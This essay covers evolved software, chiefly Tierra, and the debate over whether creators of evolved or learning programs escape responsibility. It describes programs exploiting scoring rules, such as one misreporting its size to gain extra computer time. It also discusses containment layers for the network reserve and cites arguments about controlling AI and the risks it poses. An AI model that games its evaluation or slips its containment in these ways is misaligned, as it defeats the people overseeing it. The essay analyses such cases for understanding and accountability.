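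Ray didn't expect much from the first run, in January 1990. Other researchers had told him useful results would take years. *Artificial life* (Levy, 1992) describes how Ray watched a bar chart of the population. First, programs of 79 instructions displaced the ancestor. Every program got the same amount of computer time, so a shorter one could copy itself more often. Then a program of 45 instructions began to multiply, although Ray thought a program needed at least about 60 to reproduce.

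The 45-instruction program was a parasite. It had lost the instructions for copying, but its search for the matching pattern led it to a neighboring program's copying instructions, which it used to copy itself. It could reproduce faster than the ancestor because it had just over half as many instructions to copy. But it depended on longer programs, so when parasites became too common, they ran out of hosts and their numbers fell.

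Immune hosts appeared next. They no longer stored their size and location where a parasite needed to find that information. They had to measure themselves repeatedly, which took time, but they still did better than unprotected hosts. They had almost wiped out the parasites when new parasites appeared that could measure themselves too. Ray had written none of these programs except the ancestor.

Ray had guessed that evolution might shorten the ancestor to 75 instructions. *Out of Control* reports that after one overnight run he found a program of 22 instructions that reproduced without using another program's code. It copied itself almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. Ray published the basic method, and an MIT student who tried to write such a program by hand got no lower than 31 instructions.

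In another experiment, Ray removed the advantage of being short by giving each program computer time in proportion to its size. After about 11 billion instructions, a 36-instruction program appeared that measured itself correctly, then doubled the result by shifting the binary number one place to the left, from 100100 (36) to 1001000 (72). It therefore received twice the time it was due. The program had exploited Ray's rule for allocating computer time, even though Tierra had no score to exploit.

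### A cage for the programs

Ray first planned to run his programs directly on an isolated personal computer, which he would label "containment facility" and fit with metal bars over the disk drive. Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, two artificial-life researchers at Los Alamos, suggested that he instead simulate a computer that didn't exist and let the programs evolve inside it. The programs would then use a machine language that no real computer could run, so outside the simulation they would be inactive data.

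In his 1991 paper, Ray's most urgent reason for using a virtual computer was that code evolving on real machines might turn into viruses that would be very hard to eradicate, because their "genotypes" would keep changing. But he doubted that this could happen, since ordinary machine code is probably too fragile to evolve.

According to Elon University's website, Ray had come to see the Internet as one enormous parallel computer by early 1994. That summer, at a conference on artificial life, he presented two proposals, one to preserve rain forest in Costa Rica and one to create a reserve for evolving programs on thousands of volunteers' computers. He wanted so much space because, as he explains in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995), nothing on a single machine could beat a short program that copied itself quickly, so complex programs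 had no advantage. On the network, Tierra would use only the time that a computer's owner left free. Programs that could detect idle machines and move to them would do better, perhaps by following the night around the world. Ray hoped this would set off an explosion of complexity like the one in the Cambrian period, when most major groups of animals appeared.

"Digital naturalists" would then look for programs that did something interesting, and breeders would improve them. Before selling a program, a company would "neuter" it so that it could neither reproduce nor mutate, and its evolution would end before it reached customers. Ray had made the same point to Kelly about evolved software in general, saying that one should "divorce evolution from the end user".

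Ray proposed several layers of containment. The programs would run only on virtual computers, which, according to *Network Tierra FAQ*, every owner had to install deliberately. If an evolving program requested a network address, the system would substitute the closest address of a participating machine. Ray also planned to limit how much each program could send. Sun Microsystems hired an outside expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the security.

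To reassure people, Ray compared Tierra to e-mail. The people who write e-mails cannot be controlled and are sometimes malicious, but their messages do no harm because the mail program treats them as data. The comparison was risky because data are harmless only if the software that handles them has no exploitable errors. In 1988, a worm written by a Cornell student had spread across the Internet partly through a flaw in a widely used mail program. An evolving program that happened to trigger such an error and gained more copies as a result would spread, as the 36-instruction program did. The containment therefore depended on ordinary software that people had written and checked, so an outside review made sense.

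The reserve never tested these defenses against highly complex programs. The original Tierra always ended in permanent stasis, as Ray admits in *Evolution of Complexity*, a later report on the network version. In the network version, he started with programs that had two types of parallel process: two processes copied the program, and eight collected data about other machines. After evolution, the data-collecting processes had split into two types, making three in all. Ray took this as a first sign of the kind of increase in complexity he was looking for, but he wrote that digital evolution had "a very limited record of accomplishments". He reported no program that anyone had turned into a product.

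### Kelly's bargain

In 1994, while Ray was planning the reserve, Kelly drew much bolder conclusions from Tierra, Hillis's evolved sorters and conversations with other researchers. He predicted that evolved software would repair itself and that nobody would understand it. He also predicted that survival would replace correctness as the standard for judging it, and that people would have to give up control in return for its power.

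The prediction about repair came mainly from the computer scientist David Ackley, who expected large programs to spend 99 percent of their computing on keeping themselves going. Kelly imagined a telephone system that no engineer could fix but that would heal itself when it faltered. Individual programs in Tierra couldn't repair themselves. When a bit flip broke one, the reaper eventually deleted it, and copies of other programs filled the space. The population recovered, but only in the sense that copying continued. A telephone system also has to connect calls, and evolution will restore that ability only if somebody makes reproduction depend on it. In the original Tierra, instructions for connecting calls would have handicapped a program by making it longer and slower to copy.

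In *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology*, Ray (1993) wrote that freely evolving programs do no useful work, and that people would have to breed them to get it. Such programs may not even survive, as Stahl's only run had shown.

Kelly was closer to the truth about understanding. Ray found evolved machine code much harder to read than code that people had written, and programs with several parallel processes were harder still. He spent a large part of the network project on tools for analyzing them, but these automated only part of the analysis. Still, he kept a record of every birth and death in Tierra, isolated particular hosts and parasites, and worked out how the parasites reproduced and why some hosts were immune. He also understood the 22-instruction program well enough to explain its method to others. These programs were tiny, though, and Kelly was thinking of aviation software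 with millions of lines.

As for survival, Ackley argued that correctness is a property of small systems and that people will judge large ones by how well they respond to the unexpected. This is reasonable if "survival" means that a system keeps doing its job as conditions change. In Tierra, it meant only that a program left copies. The 36-instruction program survived better than its rivals because it reported the wrong size. Stahl's second program survived everything in its world but accomplished nothing. A program can survive in this sense and still be useless to the people who run it, so they have to define its job, which brings back a form of correctness.

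Ray was more moderate here too. He thought evolution was unsuitable for accounting and other software that must calculate precisely, but better suited to vaguer tasks such as recognizing patterns. He argued that an owner can't check a puppy's neural circuits before raising it as a guard dog, but can see whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to the family. Similarly, people could test what evolved software does without verifying its code. The argument works when mistakes are tolerable and tests resemble later use. It doesn't support Hillis's willingness to fly with evolved software, because an aircraft must be far more reliable than a guard dog.

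Kelly's last prediction, that people gain power by giving up control, rests partly on an exchange between a student and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. The student asked how one could be sure that evolution wouldn't produce things one doesn't want. Kauffman answered that one can't, and Kelly added that a list of everything unacceptable would be too long to be practical. This is a serious problem for anyone who tries to remove bad results one at a time. But Tierra didn't need a list of the harmful things a program might do to other computers, because Ray limited what its programs could reach. Its virtual machine offered 32 instructions, and none of them gave access to the disk or to the real computer's memory.

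Ray and Stahl gave up control over details but kept control over the conditions and over whether their experiments continued. Ray couldn't choose which programs would appear, and he didn't foresee the parasites. He could still change the mutation rates, reward larger programs instead of smaller ones, load the soup with programs from earlier runs or switch off the computer. Stahl had similar powers.

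The Internet reserve would have affected control more than evolution did. Any volunteer could have shut down Tierra on their own machine, which Ray remarked the programs there would experience as a local catastrophe. But stopping the whole experiment would have required thousands of people to act, and Ray expected to have no account on many of their machines. Anyone who spreads hand-written software across other people's computers faces the same difficulty.

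### Breeder, gardener, parent, owner or god

People who call software an organism usually give its creator a matching role, and each role suggests different duties. Ray wrote about breeding and domestication, Turing about educating a child machine, and Stahl about being a god.

| Role | What the person controls | Duty it suggests | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeder | Which individuals reproduce | To choose parents carefully and keep harmful offspring from spreading | A breeder doesn't write the laws of inheritance |
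| Gardener | Soil, water, weeding and fences | To inspect what grows and keep it within bounds | A gardener works with soil and weather that already exist |
| Parent | Upbringing and some of the surroundings | To teach, supervise and eventually let go | A grown child can answer for its own actions |
| Owner of an animal | Training, and where the animal may go | To restrain the animal and warn others | An owner didn't design the animal |
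| God | Everything, including the laws of the world | To care for the creatures in it | The comparison leaves out people in the outside world |

Comparing the creator to a parent most helps a creator who wants to avoid blame, because we expect parents' responsibility to shrink as their child grows up. But it shrinks because the child takes it over, and nobody takes it over when a programmer releases Tierra's 22-instruction program. Comparing the program to an animal avoids this problem, since a dog never becomes responsible for its bites, and the law has long dealt with such cases.

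Thinking of programs as organisms gave Ray more reasons for precaution. In the original Tierra he wrote the rules, confined the programs and decided when to stop, though he did not breed them. He wrote in 1993 that each species pursues its own survival without regard for others, so people should confine freely evolving artificial entities at least until they understand what these can do. He thought confinement might not be enough, because the programs' interests could still conflict with ours. He therefore also wanted to restrict the devices they could access, and mentioned the film *Terminator 2*, in which the computers' devices include nuclear weapons.

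Stahl asked whether the creator of an artificial universe would owe continued existence to intelligent beings that evolved in it, or could turn it off without guilt. He had no reason to hesitate over turning off his own programs. His question is about the creator's duties to the creatures. A user harmed by evolved software has a separate question, about the creator's duties to other people, and one can take either question seriously without answering the other.

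### What the names leave out

Levy writes that the arms race in Tierra arose without any manipulation. Ray didn't intervene during the run, but he had made many decisions beforehand. He gave every program the same amount of time, which favored short ones. He also let programs run each other's instructions but write only in their own memory. Ray didn't design the parasites, but they couldn't have evolved if he had barred programs from running each other's code.

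The sentence "a parasite evolved" leaves out Ray's decisions. A fuller description is clumsier but includes them: a copying fault that Ray had introduced on purpose produced a program that used another program's instructions, which his operating system allowed, and the new program multiplied because his time-sharing rule favored short programs. In biology, the short sentence leaves nobody out, because nobody set the rules of natural selection.

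The literary scholar Katherine Hayles examined how such stories work. In her account, observers saw bar graphs on the screen showing how many programs there were of each length. People found the "strategies" afterwards by studying the code. Words such as "mother cell", "ancestor" and "parasite" made changes in computer memory sound like a struggle for survival. A promotional video from the Santa Fe Institute, a center of artificial-life research, also showed the programs with bodies like stylized ants and the reaper as a death's head. Hayles argues that these pictures blur the difference between executing code and behaving. We tend to think of behavior as the independent action of an agent with purposes, so we start to attribute purposes to the code.

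She doesn't regard the biological terms as mere decoration, however. Ray designed Tierra to produce evolution, and names like "parasite" describe what he hoped such a system could produce. This makes her criticism more useful for questions of control. If the resemblance to life is partly a design goal, it is evidence of the designer's intent and can't also show that the designer had nothing to do with the result.

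The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich did fieldwork among artificial-life researchers in the 1990s. In *Silicon Second Nature* (1998), he argued that they had built their own culture's ideas about competition, kinship and creation into their simulated worlds, then took what happened there as evidence about life in general. Tierra supports his argument in part. Scarce computer time and a reaper make competition inevitable, so its appearance is little evidence about life in general. But the particular forms it took, such as hosts that stopped recording their own location, surprised Ray and don't obviously follow from his assumptions.

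Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected to the hype rather than the research. In her 1995 review of Kelly's *Out of Control*, she worried about the power the book gave to words such as "evolution" and compared its attitude to religious faith. She shared Kelly's sense of wonder and believed that biologically inspired methods were the future of computing. But Kelly suggested that life emerges from the interaction of many simple parts in a way beyond understanding, whereas scientists try to explain how this happens. She also feared that exaggerated hopes would lead to equally exaggerated disappointment, as they had in artificial intelligence. Her view at the time, that these methods were promising but unproven, has held up better than Kelly's forecast.

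None of these critics measured whether such language changes whom people hold responsible. In a related experiment, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues described the same kind of system to some people as a tool that an artist used and to others as an agent that created the work. People who read about a tool gave the artist more responsibility. The study was about credit for a picture and didn't test the word "organism", so we can't assume the same effect when programs called organisms cause harm. Still, it gives some reason to think that the choice of words can affect whom people hold responsible.

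### When the comparison helps engineers

Biological language also has defenders who use it to build better software. Ray, for example, took the idea for his pattern-matching jumps from molecules, and it helped his programs tolerate mutations that would have destroyed ordinary machine code.

In *Conscientious Software*, Gabriel and Goldman, who worked at Sun Microsystems, argue more broadly that engineers should stop treating software as a finished product that never changes after release. They think software should be more like a living thing, which monitors its own health, adapts to its surroundings and repairs damage. They assume that failures are unavoidable, because specifications contain mistakes, requirements change, and a program may have too many interacting parts for anybody to test every combination.

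Their best example dates from around 1958, when John McCarthy was designing Lisp. Lisp programs build lists in memory and often stop using them, and the abandoned pieces eventually fill the memory. McCarthy could have required programmers to release each piece by hand, but this would have made simple programs complicated. Instead, the first developers let a program run until it had no memory left. A separate routine then found the pieces that the program could no longer reach and made them available again. If the program refers to piece A and A refers to B, the routine keeps both. If nothing leads to C, the routine reclaims it. Programmers call this garbage collection, and many modern languages depend on it.

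Gabriel and Goldman consider this a form of self-repair, and they want engineers to use it much more widely. A system would test itself continually and send the results to its developers. It would lend memory and other resources to components for a limited time, so that it got them back if a component crashed. Engineers would also separate the code that does the work from the code that keeps the system running. Gabriel and Goldman point out that if both parts have to carry out the same difficult procedure, they may contain the same mistake, and the repair will then fail.

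They also accept that some errors aren't worth repairing. In a video player, a mistake in the code that displays the picture may only make the picture worse, but one in the code that finds essential information about the file can prevent the video from playing. Following the computer scientist Martin Rinard, they call the first kind of code forgiving and the second unforgiving.

This is far more specific than Kelly's self-healing telephone network, and it doesn't replace correctness with survival. A garbage collector that reclaimed memory still in use would ruin the program. Engineers can tolerate errors in one part of a system because they have made another part reliable, and they have to know which parts must be reliable and which can tolerate errors.

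The paper's weakness is its moral vocabulary. Gabriel and Goldman write that software should "take responsibility for itself", but the designs they propose give people more to do, because somebody has to write the tests, read the results and decide which errors the system may ignore. Their comparison of software to organisms is useful as a list of abilities that software ought to have, but taken literally, it would suggest that a program could relieve its developers of responsibility.

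### "Grown, not built"

People are again describing software as grown, now that there are large language models, although developers don't usually breed these. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a single model. Nobody chooses the numbers individually or can tell from reading them what the model will do. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are grown more than built. Amodei compares training to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria, where people set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure.

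He concludes that researchers urgently need better methods for examining what happens inside the models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use almost the same comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted". They conclude that developers can't reliably give a powerful AI the goals they want, and that the world should stop trying to build one that surpasses people. The essay and the book both start from the fact that nobody wrote the model's inner workings. Whether to improve inspection or stop development depends on further claims about how well inspection can work and how much damage a failure would do.

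## Does evolving a program free its creator from responsibility for it?

Matthias's case for excusing the creator begins with ordinary machines, where whoever controls the machine is responsible for it. The manufacturer's manual describes how the machine behaves in normal use, so an operator who has the manual knows what to expect and is responsible from then on for what the machine does. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is himself at fault, but if the candle explodes, Matthias blames the manufacturer, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

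Sometimes nobody is at fault for an accident. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute delay before radio signals arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, the technician doesn't deserve blame, and society bears the loss. Matthias then supposes the vehicle steers itself, using stored images of the terrain it has crossed and estimates of how hard each stretch was. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the programmer can say that the method was suitable, the code was correct, and the vehicle acted on experience gathered on Mars.

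### The argument step by step

Matthias sums up his reasons in a numbered list at the end of his paper. Together with the premise about control that he introduces earlier, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. A programmer who writes every statement has this control. She can explain how the program works, and other people can check it.
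3. Newer techniques take control away from her. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned from its numbers, and in GP a machine writes the program.
4. The creator of evolved software therefore doesn't know its exact code and can't check it for errors. If the software keeps learning in use, she can't predict its behavior either, because its surroundings help to shape it.
5. So she lacks the control that responsibility requires, and it is unjust to blame her for what the software does.
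6. The operator has no more control than she does, so nobody is justly responsible. This is the responsibility gap.

He adds that society can't avoid the problem by giving up such machines. In his view, tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that people can verify.

Matthias considers an elevator that learns by trial and error and strands an executive on the 34th floor. He grants that the manufacturer may have a mathematical proof that waiting times will approach the best possible average. But the proof doesn't cover any particular wait, and learning by trial and error requires making errors. He concludes that the manufacturer couldn't have predicted or prevented this error and isn't responsible for it.

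In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer may still be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual doesn't properly warn of the dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. But the concession weakens his argument. A manufacturer can warn only of dangers it knows about, so Matthias accepts that it can know enough to have a duty. If it can be responsible for leaving out a warning, it is hard to see why it couldn't be responsible for choosing a bad score or skipping a test, since it makes those decisions with the same general knowledge and also before anybody gets hurt.

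### How much control does the creator lose?

The fourth premise is too strong for a program evolved before release, because its creator has the exact code and can sometimes check it completely, as with Hillis's sorting networks. She gave up choosing the program's individual statements, but she made all the decisions that shaped the run, and she decides whether to release the result.

Matthias treats this as a loss of control over what the program does, but programmers can often limit a program's behavior without choosing its statements. The elevator's manufacturer could have added a rule that anybody who has waited five minutes gets the next free car. If the rule is in fixed code outside the part that learns, it applies whatever the system has learned. The average wait might have been slightly longer, but the executive would have made his meeting. The manufacturer could have prevented the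 half-hour wait without predicting it.

The robot pet that gallops into a child is similar. It learned to gallop because somebody made saving battery a goal but didn't make it a goal to avoid hitting people at speed. A limit on the motors would have helped even if nobody had foreseen the galloping. In the late 1990s, Greg Hornby and his colleagues at Sony evolved gaits for real robot pets, and the company put one of them into its first consumer model. Sony evolved that gait before release, so it could watch the robot walk before selling it.

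The claim that society has no alternative is also weak for evolved software. Evolution hasn't replaced ordinary programming, and people often use it because it is cheaper or gives a better result. A creator who evolves a program when an ordinary one could do the job should have a reason, because the evolved program's faults may be harder to find. Matthias's example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist is more persuasive, since a fallible program may be better than none. This can justify using the program, but it doesn't excuse its creator for making it carelessly.

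Matthias's argument is much stronger for programs that evolve in use. Suppose a program adopts a new version every night, based on one customer's data. After a year, 365 versions have replaced the one its creator tested, and she may never have seen the data that shaped them. She could still have required each version to pass a fixed set of tests before taking over, and let the customer return to an earlier one. Matthias points out that no person can supervise 16 elevators in a 90-floor building in real time, but these tests would run automatically between versions. They would slow adaptation and miss some faults. If such a fault causes harm after the creator has taken every reasonable precaution, it does seem unjust to blame her.

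### Which error, and how many

Matthias considers the objection that creators can predict errors statistically. He writes that even if 97 percent of elevators perform within 1 percent of the optimum, this doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't help with the question of responsibility.

He is right that it isn't a guarantee, but responsibility rarely requires one. A manufacturer with 10,000 elevators in service would know that about 300 of them perform worse than that. Without knowing which 300, it could still warn its customers, add the five-minute rule or set up a telephone line for complaints. Similarly, we expect car makers to fit seat belts even though they can't know who will be hurt in a crash.

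The creator can also influence what kinds of errors occur. The designers of the lung cancer program made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this meant more false alarms. Their program used neural networks, but a GP user faces the same decision when choosing the fitness function. Suppose a run produces two good candidates, and the team tries them on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have cancer. Each false alarm adds 1 to a program's penalty, and each missed cancer adds either 20 or 50.

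| Program | Missed cancers | False alarms | Penalty if a miss counts 20 | Penalty if a miss counts 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 190 | 210 | 240 |
| B | 5 | 19 | 119 | 269 |

The lower penalty wins, so B wins if a miss counts 20 and A wins if it counts 50. By choosing 50, the team catches four more cancers and accepts 171 more false alarms. It has decided roughly how many healthy patients will get a frightening diagnosis, though it can't tell which ones. Matthias thinks the programmer is not responsible for false alarms, because she has correctly moved the errors to where they do less harm. That is a good defense of her decision, but it also implies that she made it knowingly, so the patients can reasonably ask for her reasons.

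However, a low error rate doesn't guarantee that a program is safe. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, discuss "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning theory. For some problems, it can be used to prove that a system will very probably make few errors, but not that those few won't be disastrous. Two elevators may each go wrong once in 1,000 trips, one by arriving a minute late and the other by opening its doors onto an empty shaft. Creators therefore have to look for the worst errors as well as measure how often errors occur.

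Such predictions also depend on assumptions, for example that the training data resemble what the program will meet in later use. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, emphasize that these assumptions are conjectures, which limits how well anybody can predict a learning robot. They still ask about responsibility despite these limits, and they call for research that would help people anticipate harmful errors and cope with them. Creators would have no reason to do such research if ignorance always excused them.

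### Does responsibility require control?

Marino and Tamburrini accept that the makers of a learning robot may lack full control over it, but deny that responsibility always requires control. Parents sometimes have to answer for damage their children cause if they failed to educate or watch them properly, and pet owners and employers are in a similar position. Producers may have to answer for harm because they profit from the product, a principle that goes back to the Latin maxim *ubi commoda, ibi incommoda* (whoever has the benefits also has the burdens). In such cases, people first ask which damages society can tolerate and who should compensate the victims. They don't need to find a person who controlled the whole chain of events.

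This is a good answer to Matthias's claim that traditional concepts can't bridge the gap, because he deliberately discusses moral and legal responsibility together. But it doesn't show that the creator deserves blame. Marino and Tamburrini limit the alleged gap to moral responsibility and then move to other kinds of responsibility. A company may owe compensation for an accident that was nobody's fault, but its programmers may feel that resentment against them would be unfair.

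Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, address moral responsibility by picturing an artificial agent controlled by a table that determines what it does. If the agent can't modify the table, its designer is fully responsible for its behavior. Even if the agent can modify the whole table, learns and has something like intentions, the designer still has strong moral responsibility. A user may see only an agent that seems to act by itself, but the designer can also see the table and knows whether the agent can modify it.

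By this standard, the creator of a program evolved before release would be fully responsible, because the program no longer changes when people use it. If a program evolves in use, one reason to agree with Grodzinsky and colleagues is that somebody decided to let it change. But this doesn't settle how much of the program's later behavior that person is responsible for. Someone who lets a program adjust one number has a much better idea of what may happen than someone who lets it rewrite every instruction.

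Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), separates being answerable from being blameworthy. His main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer because he caused a kind of harm that drivers are obliged to guard against. He may answer briefly, explaining that he drove carefully and could not have stopped, and that he respects what they have lost. He would wrong them again if he shrugged and called it bad luck.

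Matthias writes that a person is responsible if she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or if she is a fitting target of attitudes such as resentment and praise. He directs his argument about control at the second meaning. In the first sense, creators of evolved software can usually be responsible without explaining every operation in the program, because they can explain why they chose a score, what they tested and why they thought the program was ready.

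Kiener's account is less helpful about what should follow from the answer. Every answerable person might sincerely say they had done their best, and the victims would still not know whether to believe them. Creators can make their answers more credible by keeping the fitness function, the test results and a record of the winning program's ancestors.

### Many hands and a convenient scapegoat

The argument so far has mostly followed Matthias in imagining a single creator. In practice, one person may write the evolutionary system, another choose the score, a third supply the data and a manager approve the release. In 1996, eight years before Matthias's paper, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how such arrangements weaken accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who include Nissenbaum, list her four barriers:

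- "many hands", when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to decide who is responsible;
- "bugs", when developers excuse errors by calling them unavoidable;
- the computer as scapegoat, when people blame the machine as if it were a moral actor;
- ownership without liability, when companies own software but deny responsibility for what it does.

None of these barriers requires software that learns or evolves. One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its hand-written code contained errors, but the manufacturer had also left out hardware safety locks that earlier models had, and Fritz Hager, a physicist at one of the hospitals, had to help work out what was going wrong. Matthias's picture of traditional programming, in which people can always find an error and trace it to the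 programmer, is too simple even for hand-written software.

Sharing responsibility among several people can also make an accident more likely. Suppose four people check an evolved program, and each would independently miss a certain fault 20 percent of the time. All four would miss it in only 0.16 percent of cases. If one person relies on the others and misses it half the time, the figure rises to 0.4 percent. If all four do this, it rises to 6.25 percent, about 39 times the original. Each of them can truthfully say that their carelessness made little difference as long as the others did their jobs. This is a reason to assign each check to a named person, but it doesn't show that nobody was at fault.

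Matthias's own argument resembles two of Nissenbaum's other barriers. He writes that errors are necessary features of learning systems, which is a version of the excuse about bugs. He also concludes that people must attribute certain errors to the machine and not to its designer or operator. That would make the machine a scapegoat unless people had first ruled out a careless score, a missing test or a premature release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias's gap as part of this broader difficulty, since harm is harder to link to any one person when people and technology share tasks.

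### Is there a gap left?

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts the philosophical replies by whether the writer doubts that responsibility gaps exist, accepts them without much concern, or worries about them.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that a war can be just only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow thought that if an autonomous weapon kills people it shouldn't, one can't fairly blame the programmers, who may have warned the army of the risk, or the commanding officer, who didn't choose the target, and that it makes no sense to punish the machine. He concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons. He shares Matthias's view of control but not his belief that we have to accept the machines. His argument suggests that creators who can't control a dangerous evolved program have a reason not to release it. If they release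 it anyway, they may be to blame, and their lack of control would hardly excuse them.

John Danaher described a different gap in 2016. After a serious harm, people want to punish somebody who deserves it. If machines cause more of the harm and nobody deserves punishment, this wish goes unsatisfied, and people may turn on someone innocent. This psychological and social risk could arise even if philosophers agreed that nobody was to blame.

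More recently, Danaher argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome, because some decisions are tragic, meaning that every option violates something important, and it can be a relief to let a machine make them. This may be true for the person who would otherwise have to decide at a patient's bedside. But with an evolved program, somebody has usually made the general choice already. A team that counts a missed cancer as being as bad as 50 false alarms has decided how to trade one harm against the other, even if it did so without meeting the patients.

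Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue most directly against the responsibility gap in *The risks of autonomous machines*. A gap would exist only if blame were appropriate and there were nobody to blame. They argue that some harms are blameless and that blame for the others falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators or others. The loss of the Mars vehicle that the technician steered from Earth was blameless, and Matthias himself sees nothing wrong with that. If an evolved program fails even though everybody took enough care, that also seems to be an accident, but anyone who didn't take enough care deserves some blame. For Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, the real problem is whether the machine's risks are morally acceptable, and they call it a control gap when those risks are not.

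This seems largely right, and it moves the discussion to a question that engineers can investigate. It is hard to say how much care is enough when a technique is new. Indirect blame depends on what creators could reasonably have learned at the time. Hardly anyone could have blamed Feldt in 1997 for not expecting his brake controllers' exploit, but after so many published cases, a designer in 2026 would have much less excuse.

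Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also denies that technology creates a gap. He points out that moral responsibility takes several forms, so people can still demand answers or changes when blame would be out of place. Königs (2022) accepts that autonomous robots create gaps but doesn't think they have to be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), objects that this makes no sense, because a responsibility gap is by definition something that should trouble us. He may be right about the word "gap", but then the disagreement is partly about wording. Königs could call the same cases blameless accidents, and we would still have to ask whether there are too many of them.

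Other recent papers suggest that the term "responsibility gap" covers too much. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divided it into problems of culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which means caring about harm before it happens. For an evolved program, a missing log mainly harms accountability, while a team in which nobody looks for exploits lacks active responsibility. The later *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) finds the current concept defective and proposes splitting it into epistemic gaps, which concern knowledge, and control misalignments. A company that can't find out who changed a fitness function has an epistemic gap, and the remedy would be better records. If only the vendor can stop a program that is evolving in a customer's building, the problem is control,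 and the remedy would be to give the customer a switch.

Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace much of the debate to an older disagreement about how important attitudes such as resentment are to responsibility. Philosophers who regard resentment as central will see a gap wherever nobody is a fitting target for it, while those who care more about answers and repair will usually find somebody who can provide them. That disagreement, which no discovery about GP will settle, helps explain why the positions are so hard to reconcile.

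### Could the software answer for itself?

If nobody can fairly take the blame, one could try to hold the software responsible. Matthias tried this in a later chapter, *From coder to creator* (2009), which adds that machines may have better sensors, faster processors and perfect memory, so people can't supervise their decisions in real time. The chapter proposes five criteria for purely legal responsibility, which are supposed to fit both analytic philosophy and legal practice. They are meant to avoid the mind-body problem, so that a court wouldn't have to decide whether a machine is conscious. There is some precedent, since a company can owe money without having a mind.

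The main objection to making machines legally responsible is that people could hide behind them. Antonia Waltermann (2021) considers this objection a misconception, along with the ideas that machines can't or shouldn't be legally responsible because they aren't "real agents". Whether people could hide this way depends largely on whether the machine's responsibility replaces theirs or is added to it. Suppose a company makes an evolved program legally responsible, gives it a fund of $100,000 and owes nothing more. If the program causes $1 million of damage, the victims lose $900,000, and the company has little reason to make the next program safer. If the company must pay the rest, the victims are better off, but the company is still responsible.

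Such proposals also don't fit most evolved software. A responsible agent normally has to understand a rule and be able to follow it. The spirals program can only classify points, so accusing it of negligence would serve no purpose.

Bernd Carsten Stahl, who is not the Stahl of the 1960 self-copying program, avoids this difficulty with a weaker notion of responsibility. In *Responsible computers?* (2006), he accepts that computers lack freedom, emotions and fear of punishment, so they don't meet the usual conditions. But people assign responsibility mostly to discourage harm and improve society. Stahl therefore suggests "quasi-responsibility", in which people connect a computer with an outcome and attach sanctions, without asking whether the computer is an agent. *From coder to creator* mentions this as another way the gap could be handled.

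Stahl's example is the planning software of a large corporation, which may affect profits and eliminate jobs. So many people have worked on it that nobody can trace its decisions to individuals. If it did harm, a court could "sentence" the software to death by forbidding its use, or people could agree that using it was blameworthy. Stahl calls this a mid-range solution, between blaming one person and reforming society. Its advantage is that people could stop a harmful system before they had worked out who was at fault.

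He concedes that the sanctions would eventually fall on people, and he insists that quasi-responsibility must not excuse them. He also leaves open whether quasi-responsibility applies to the hardware, the software or both. This is a serious problem for evolved programs, because deleting the offending program may achieve nothing. When Poudel and colleagues evolved programs to save memory, two of four runs found the same exploit. If a court had banned the first program, the other run would still have produced one with the same exploit, because the fault was in the evaluator. An effective sanction would have to make someone change the evaluator, and that person has ordinary responsibility for doing so.

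### What each decision requires

Since nobody else can answer for the program, it makes sense to examine its creator's decisions one at a time. She had a duty to reduce a risk if she could have known of it in general terms and reduced it with reasonable effort or expense. For the robot pet, we would ask why the score counted only battery life, whether anybody tested the robot near child-sized obstacles, and why the motors had no speed limit. If all these questions have good answers, the collision may have been an accident. If not, the creator isn't excused by the fact that she never wrote the code for galloping.

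A program's creator often shares decisions with other people, but each person still has the full duty. If two people were both supposed to look for exploits and neither did, each failed in that duty.

| The creator's decision | The duty it supports | Who else may share it |
|---|---|---|
| To evolve the program instead of writing it | To consider whether an ordinary program would be safer or easier to check | The client or manager who orders the program |
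| Primitives, or the language model and the code it may edit | To leave out dangerous operations and limit what the program can reach | The developers of the evolutionary system or the model |
| The fitness function | To look for exploits and justify how it weighs different harms | Experts in the field, and whoever specifies the task |
| The test cases | To cover the expected conditions of use and keep some tests out of the search | Whoever supplies the data |
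| The size limit and stopping rule | To allow enough search for an adequate program, and not to accept a poor one because time ran out | Whoever sets the budget |
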